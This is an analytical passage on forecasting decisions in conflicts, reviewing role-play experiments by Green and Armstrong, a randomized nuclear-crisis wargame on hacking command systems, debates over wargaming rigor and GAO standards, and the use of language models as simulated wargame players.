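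A planner can run several sessions and use the most common result. When Green took the most common result for each of the eight conflicts, simulated interaction was right in seven and the game theorists were right in three. Combining sessions improves accuracy because the wrong results are spread across different decisions. Suppose each session has a 60 percent chance of ending in the real decision, with the remaining 40 percent spread evenly over three wrong ones. In ten independent sessions, the real decision will be the single most common result about 91 percent of the time. In Telco Takeover, only 40 percent of sessions reached the real decision, but it was still the most common result because the other sessions were split among different wrong ones.

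Adding role-play sessions that tend toward the same mistake only makes the wrong forecast look more reliable. In the Artists Protest case, the Dutch government gave in to the artists, but the role-players most often chose a different, though similar, settlement.

Armstrong goes further and treats the share of sessions that end in a decision as the probability of that decision, so four strikes in five sessions mean an 80 percent chance of a strike. Eight conflicts are too few to test this. A researcher would need dozens to check whether strikes follow about 80 percent of the time when four in five sessions end in one. Until someone does that, it is safer to use the sessions only to predict the most likely decision.

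### Expertise, analogies and role thinking

Experts did little better than novices at forecasting the decisions, so the poor scores of the students who judged alone probably weren't due to their limited knowledge of the conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, put the eight conflicts to specialists in conflict management, forecasting and the relevant fields. The experts were right 32 percent of the time and novices 29 percent. Experts with less than five years' experience did slightly better than those with more. INFORMS, in *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, reported that high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 percent.

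Experts forecast more accurately when the researchers structured how they used their knowledge. In Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated how closely each resembled the present one, and matched its outcome to an option on the list of possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. The figure was 60 percent, from only 23 forecasts, when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest. Some experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies, and they would have been more accurate if they had followed the highest-rated one.

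In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) used nine conflicts to test the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation, then forecast its decision. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the undergraduates 33 percent, while random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 percent of the time. In the 1980s, Armstrong had given role descriptions to 48 pairs of students who discussed two of the conflicts without acting them out. Their forecasts hardly differed from those of pairs without the descriptions.

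Armstrong concluded that interaction made the difference. A forecaster working alone has to guess how one side will respond to an offer, how the other will answer, and so on until they settle, while role-players only have to respond to the last thing someone said to them. Schelling's point about options that would never occur to a person cannot explain the gain, because everyone had the same list of options and the role-players were better at choosing from it.

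The Panalba case complicates this account. No opponent was present, yet 76 percent of the 83 boards chose to fight the regulators, as Upjohn had done, and none withdrew the drug. When another research team asked individuals to imagine being a director and send in a vote, 39 percent would have withdrawn it, but no board did so in the same team's role-played meetings. Sitting among fellow directors was apparently enough to change the decision. The role thinkers, unlike the role-players, also met nobody and made forecasts instead of decisions. The experiments show that imagining a role is a poor substitute for playing it with other people, but they do not separate the effect of facing an adversary from the effect of making a decision in a group.

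### Objections and replies

Green wrote to 558 game theorists for the 2002 study, and 21 sent usable forecasts. Most of those who gave a reason for refusing said they were too busy, but six thought game theory was the wrong tool for the problems. Armstrong argued that the volunteers should, if anything, be more interested and capable than those who didn't take part. Green found that neither longer experience nor more time on the task made the game theorists' forecasts more accurate.

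A harder objection is that Green had no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. He had defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. Five economics students read the game theorists' accounts of their reasoning and rated how far they had applied game theory on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.2. By 2005 Green accepted that someone could plausibly say he had tested game theorists and not game theory. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case for role-play over unaided judgement. This comparison matters most for wargames, since few commanders would consult a game theorist if they didn't run a wargame.

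Commenting on the 2002 study, Erev, Roth and two colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green responded by looking up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as civil unrest, competition over a shared resource and rivalry among a few firms, and chose his three new cases to match. The game theorists' average rose to 39 percent on these, from 26 percent on the earlier five. Simulated interaction scored 63 percent. The results supported the commentators' point that the type of conflict matters, but the game theorists did not outperform the role-players in any of the eight cases.

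Eight conflicts is a small sample, even with 105 role-play forecasts, because ten sessions on one dispute provide little evidence about how well role-play would forecast another. If the two methods were equally good, role-play would beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts with probability 1/2⁸, or 0.004, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. However, this does not show that the eight conflicts are representative of conflicts in general.

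Armstrong had warned that researchers may pick cases with surprising endings, which make ordinary judgement look bad. Students judging alone scored well below chance in three of the conflicts in the table, which gives some reason for concern. Green checked for this bias by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction removed 49 percent of the error in the easy ones and 45 percent in the hard ones, so its advantage does not seem to depend on surprises.

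Green also conceded that he or others had written most of the option lists after the conflicts had ended. Someone who knows the outcome may leave out plausible alternatives or make the right one sound too appealing. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since they all saw the same lists. The lists for the 55% Pay Plan and the Nurses Dispute were written before the outcomes. In those two conflicts, simulated interaction averaged 71 percent, against just under 40 percent for both game theorists and students judging alone. In real use, planners also can't be sure that the list includes what will happen.

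In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) told the commentators that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Armstrong also called for replication, but he was not a neutral referee. He had supplied much of the data and, with the editor's permission, had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt with the reviewers' concerns. In 2005 Green could identify no comparison of such methods on real conflicts other than his own and Armstrong's, and the role-thinking study was also theirs. The closest thing to a replication is in the table. Armstrong's role-plays of Artists Protest, Distribution Channel and the 55% Pay Plan averaged 55 percent correct, and Green's role-plays of the other five conflicts, with different students, averaged 66 percent. The method evidently works outside Armstrong's own sessions, though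 a replication by a skeptic would be more convincing.

### How far the results reach into wargaming

Only the Water Dispute resembles the subject of a military wargame. In 1975 Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together. The options were that Syria would release more water, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Iraq would declare war. In reality Syria released water, as it did in nine of the ten role-plays.

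Six of eight game theorists also predicted the outcome correctly, and structured analogies did as well as role-play, at 92 percent. The gap between role-players and game theorists means little, because with so few forecasts, a gap at least this wide in role-play's favor would appear about four times in ten even if the methods were equally accurate. The dispute also ended peacefully. Students in a classroom, with no army and no rivals at home, may find it easier to compromise than a military dictator would, in which case they could have been right for the wrong reason. A dispute that ended in war would test that better.

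The result weakens the complaint that a crisis game reveals only how its players think, because students with a page or two of briefing anticipated what two Middle Eastern governments did. The best way to instruct such players is unsettled. Armstrong did not know whether to tell them to act as they themselves would in the role or as they believe the real person would, and he advised running some sessions each way. Someone playing a Red commander in a wargame faces the same choice, which could change the game's result.

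In a wargame, players usually make many decisions. Suppose a campaign turns on five, and players match the real decision 62 percent of the time at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of matching all five is 0.62⁵, or 9 percent. Even this assumes that the control cell correctly judges every battle in between. Bad rulings could not affect Green's players, because their conflicts ended when the parties agreed or refused.

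Armstrong expected role-play to work best with two parties, and his evidence for larger groups is less encouraging. Students at Washington and Lee University had staged mock nominating conventions since 1908 to predict presidential nominees. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times. A coalition war involving half a dozen governments may resemble a convention more than a pay dispute.

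When a plan does depend on one choice by one adversary, role-playing is cheap enough to repeat. Green estimated that describing a conflict and running ten role-plays would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time. Armstrong suggested about ten sessions, half of them using a second, independently written description, so that a planner could see whether the wording affected the answer. He thought money was better spent on extra sessions than on elaborate realism. Joint Forces Command had done roughly the opposite with its $250 million.

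## Repeated and controlled wargames, and the dispute over rigor

Green could repeat his role-plays because they were short and cheap and needed no control cell. Other researchers have redesigned wargames in similar ways to use them as experiments. They have many teams play the same scenario, but change one fact in the briefing for some teams, chosen at random. They also choose in advance which decisions to count. If enough teams take part, a large difference between the groups is hard to explain by anything except the changed fact.

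### The International Crisis Wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) used this design to study what happens in a nuclear crisis when one government can hack the system another uses to control its weapons. Many scholars expect the vulnerable government to strike first, before it loses the ability to strike. Others think that doubts about its own weapons would make it cautious. Still others worry more about the government with the hacking tool, which may trust the tool so much that it attacks.

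The researchers ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included naval officers, graduate students, nuclear specialists, Silicon Valley technologists and a former head of state, who played online. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a country called Our State. In one scenario, its neighbor, Other State, which is equally strong and also nuclear-armed, stirs up an uprising in a border region and seizes the territory. In a second, more violent scenario, Other State invades and prepares its nuclear weapons.

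Every team received two sheets of intelligence, one on whether Our State had an "exploit", a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system and prevent a launch, and one on whether Our State's own system had the same vulnerability. Random assignment produced four groups: teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability, with only the exploit, with only the vulnerability, and with neither. Each team then wrote a plan and chose its actions from a list of sixteen, and each player filled in a survey. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

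| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario (%) | Used the exploit, second scenario (%) | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 | 92 | 11 |
| Exploit only | 41 | 82 | 21 |
| Vulnerability only | 28 | – | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | – | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the exploit. Nine percent of a little over a hundred teams is nine or ten. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about

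0.5⁹ = 0.002.

The figures for nuclear alert are weaker evidence. About 40 percent of teams with the exploit put their forces on alert in the first scenario, compared with 28 percent of the rest. With about 57 teams in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

Schneider and colleagues also conclude that fear of being hacked gives a government no immediate reason to strike first. None of the teams with only the vulnerability did so, but there were probably fewer than 30 of them, and a true rate of about 10 percent could still have produced that result. The count also could not have shown that the vulnerability made teams more cautious, because the teams with neither sheet used no nuclear weapons either. The evidence for caution comes from the surveys. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent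 in the second said it had led to nuclear restraint. These answers are useful, but people's accounts of their own motives are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

Random assignment shows that the exploit sheet changed what teams did, but not why. Schneider and colleagues attribute the change to overconfidence. Yet the sheet told players that the exploit had a high probability of success, and the researchers had made it more powerful than a real one would probably be, to test an extreme case. A team that relied on it may have just believed its briefing. The sheet also said that nobody knew how long the access would last, which gave teams a reason to use it quickly. The teams without the exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of them planned an attack on Other State's nuclear command system anyway, although nothing in their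 materials suggested it would work.

### What the controls cost

Nobody plays Other State in this game, and nobody adjudicates. Each team makes one set of decisions per scenario, and its choices in the first have no effect on the second. This is hardly a wargame by Perla's definition. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a national security website, makes a similar complaint about military games in which participants submit a plan for a fixed scenario. The contributor argues that these participants are planning rather than wargaming, because no thinking adversary opposes them. A writer for War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes such an adversary as a defining feature of wargaming.

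Schneider and colleagues left the opponent out so that they could compare plays. If the opponent could respond, no two teams would face the same situation by the third move. Schneider and colleagues note that many teams wrote plans in the form "if Other State does this, we would do that", and that some kept the exploit in reserve, as if they expected further moves. This shows that the players imagined an opponent, but Schelling's argument implies that an imagined opponent cannot replace a real one.

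The loss matters most for the finding that most worries the researchers. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling Other State's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Nineteen of these planned to combine the exploit with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. The game provides evidence only about how teams begin such a campaign, because none of them found out what Other State would do with any surviving weapons.

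It did produce some surprises, many of them in the plans that teams wrote in their own words. To protect against hacking, some teams proposed letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or automating the launch. One team wanted local commanders to retaliate even for an attack on the command system. Schneider and colleagues think such measures make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Players also kept returning to a port that the briefing booklet mentioned only in passing. The Americans in particular struggled to see why a country would fight over the region without the port.

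No one knows whether real cabinets would behave this way, because no government has faced this crisis. Unlike Green, the researchers had no real decisions to compare with the players'. They argue that games come closer to real decisions than surveys do because players discuss the problem for hours and become absorbed in it. In one comparison, 97.5 percent of the game's players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of survey respondents who read the same material. The players were therefore paying attention, but that does not make them behave like a cabinet whose own cities are at risk.

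### Craft or science

Several specialists want wargaming to move closer to social science, among them Elizabeth Bartels of RAND, Ivanka Barzashka, who founded a wargaming network at King's College London, and Jon Compton, the Pentagon official whose proposals Perla and his colleagues disputed. The best argument for this position is that a single game does not show what caused its result. If Blue has a new drone and wins, the drone may not have helped. Playing again does not settle the matter if the scenario, the players and the umpires have all changed. Writing down a hypothesis in advance also gives the sponsor a claim that can turn out to be false, unlike a general wish for insight.

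Perla was on the other side. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how professional games go wrong, Weuve, Perla and colleagues at CNA and the Naval War College (2004) write that it is generally not useful to treat games as sources of scientific evidence. They repeat Perla's comparison of the analyst to a historian, who has only one outbreak of war in 1914 to study. They say a game produces "issues raised, not lessons learned". In *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks in 2019, ED McGrady argues that games are best at telling stories and that the people quarreling over them misunderstand their power and limits.

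The comparison with history is a good one, but it also supports the critics. Historians work from documents that other historians can check, while many wargames leave few behind, so a sponsor may have only memory to rely on. The War on the Rocks contributor who complained about games without opponents also found that records often lack basic information about a game's design, scenario and insights.

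The craft side can answer that numbers may make a game seem more authoritative than it is. A tally of what 115 teams chose is precise, but it describes a crisis in which the enemy never responds. Similarly, Naval War College staff writing in War on the Rocks answer critics who say the college ignores modern data science and resists powerful new tools. The staff accept that generative AI can imitate an adversary's tactics, help with planning and produce more varied scenarios, but they deny that more technology necessarily makes analysis more rigorous. The argument after Millennium Challenge supports their view, since it was about who had overruled the game's computer models and why.

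Much of the dispute comes from using one kind of game to answer questions suited to the other. A navy needs an inventive opponent, but perhaps only one play, to learn that Red might board a tanker at the pier. It needs comparable plays with and without a drone to learn whether the drone makes Blue more willing to escalate, and it must accept a duller game. The staff must keep a record in both cases.

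### Standards both sides can use

Perla's side has its own standards. Weuve and colleagues list the ways each part of a game can fail, from its objectives to its audience. In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found ten sets of wargaming guidance in use across the Pentagon and identified 13 principles they share.

The question a wargame is meant to answer has to come first, because it determines who should play and what the staff should record. Weuve and colleagues warn that sponsors often have a second, unstated objective, such as winning support for a doctrine. Defense officials told GAO that a designer can make a game likely to reach a predetermined conclusion, and that contractors have a financial reason to please whoever is paying. Staff at one military command suspected that an aerospace company had used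 a wargame to promote systems it was selling. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group suggested letting sponsors play Red but never Blue, and never letting them adjudicate. Playing Red at least gives sponsors a reason to look for flaws in their own plans. The group also wanted an independent board to review the whole game, from its assumptions to its analysis.

Players need to be roughly suited to their roles. Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as president in a large political game, but probably not a junior naval lieutenant, who would tend to concentrate on the tactical details he knows. Red is harder to cast. Some of the guidance that GAO reviewed recommends intelligence analysts because they know the adversary. Other guidance recommends adding operations experts because analysts may not know how to draw up a realistic plan. In the International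 Crisis Wargame, players divided the cabinet posts among themselves. This made the game easy to repeat but left the match between player and role largely to chance.

For every intervention, the control cell should record what the players ordered, what the rules or the model would have produced, what the controller decided instead, and why. Weuve and colleagues list undocumented "hand waving" by controllers as a failure because it can change the players' later decisions without the analyst having a record of it, and because the controller may have been wrong. Later readers of the 2002 game needed to know the reason for a ruling but could not establish it.

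They also need the adjudication rules. A model that handles supplies well enough in a logistics game may be far too crude for a game about air combat, and only someone who can inspect it will notice that a designer has reused it. Players can also find and exploit flaws in the rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game called NAVTAG with his radars off. When the program switched from two-minute to 30-second turns, he knew that missiles were on their way, so he turned the radars on and fired. An analyst who saw only the result might have credited him with excellent tactics. Officials told GAO that they prefer government-owned software because they can see how it works. If the rules are secret, a sponsor can at least show them to reviewers with the right clearance.

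Repeating a game with the same kind of player mostly reveals that kind of player's habits. Schneider and colleagues used a wide range of players, though 71 percent were American, and they suggest that later work should compare cultures and levels of expertise. Scenarios should vary too. The War on the Rocks contributor feared that a survey of the Pentagon's games would find a few familiar scenarios and the same courses of action.

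Weuve and colleagues class the claim that a "game validated the concept" as a failure of analysis. The War on the Rocks contributor wondered whether the armed services' games always validate the services' own concepts. If they do, a favorable result is no better evidence for a concept than Blue's guaranteed victory was in 2002.

Few of these standards cost much to meet, but they depend on someone keeping records of the games. The Pentagon set up a central repository for wargames in 2015. GAO found that organizations did not have to use it, that some officials did not know it existed, and that the Army and Navy kept their data in separate systems. GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. According to GAO, the Navy, Air Force and Space Force have since carried out those on training and qualifications for their wargaming staff. The other seven remain open, including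 the one on sharing data. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had provided no update on the study that was supposed to lead to data sharing.

### Language models as players, and games about AI races

A language model, an AI system that generates text, can read a crisis briefing and write a cabinet's response in minutes. This removes the main practical obstacle to experimental wargames, finding enough people to play. It remains unclear what the extra games are evidence of.

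Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in particular actions and in overall strategy. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided for the team directly or simulated a discussion among the players first. The simulated discussions were poor and implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious problem for researchers who hope to vary the players by editing their descriptions. Newer models may do better, but researchers must test them against human players before using them as substitutes.

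A large number of plays can also mislead. If *n* plays by one model resemble one another with a correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information about decision-makers in general as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent plays. With 1,000 plays and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about ten.

A researcher could use the International Crisis Wargame to test whether a model behaves like human players, by giving it the game's briefing and comparing its choices with those of the human teams. The most important check is whether the exploit changes the model's behavior as it changed theirs, because a model could match the teams' average choices while responding to the wrong things. The game's data are online, so the results may be in a model's training data. Even if they are not, passing the test would show only that the model resembles the game's players. Green's settled disputes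 would allow a comparison with real decisions, as long as their outcomes were not in the training data.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames that would avoid this problem by keeping people as the players. Researchers would study how AI affects the players' decisions in a nuclear crisis. They could give some teams an AI adviser and others none, much as Schneider and colleagues gave exploits to only some teams.

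Intelligence Rising is a game about AI in which players act as governments and companies competing to develop it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran the game 43 times over four years. The paper reports that races were destabilizing, that players often reached international agreements that then came under strain, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

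Forty-three plays is a lot for a game this open-ended, and patterns that recur across them are good subjects for further research, but they don't measure how often real AI races would turn out badly. The account relies on what facilitators noticed, and the plays were not a controlled comparison, so a recurring pattern could come from the players, the rules or the facilitators' own expectations. Logging the rulings would help separate these causes, as would having some groups play under a changed rule, such as one that made agreements easier to verify, and counting how many agreements survived.
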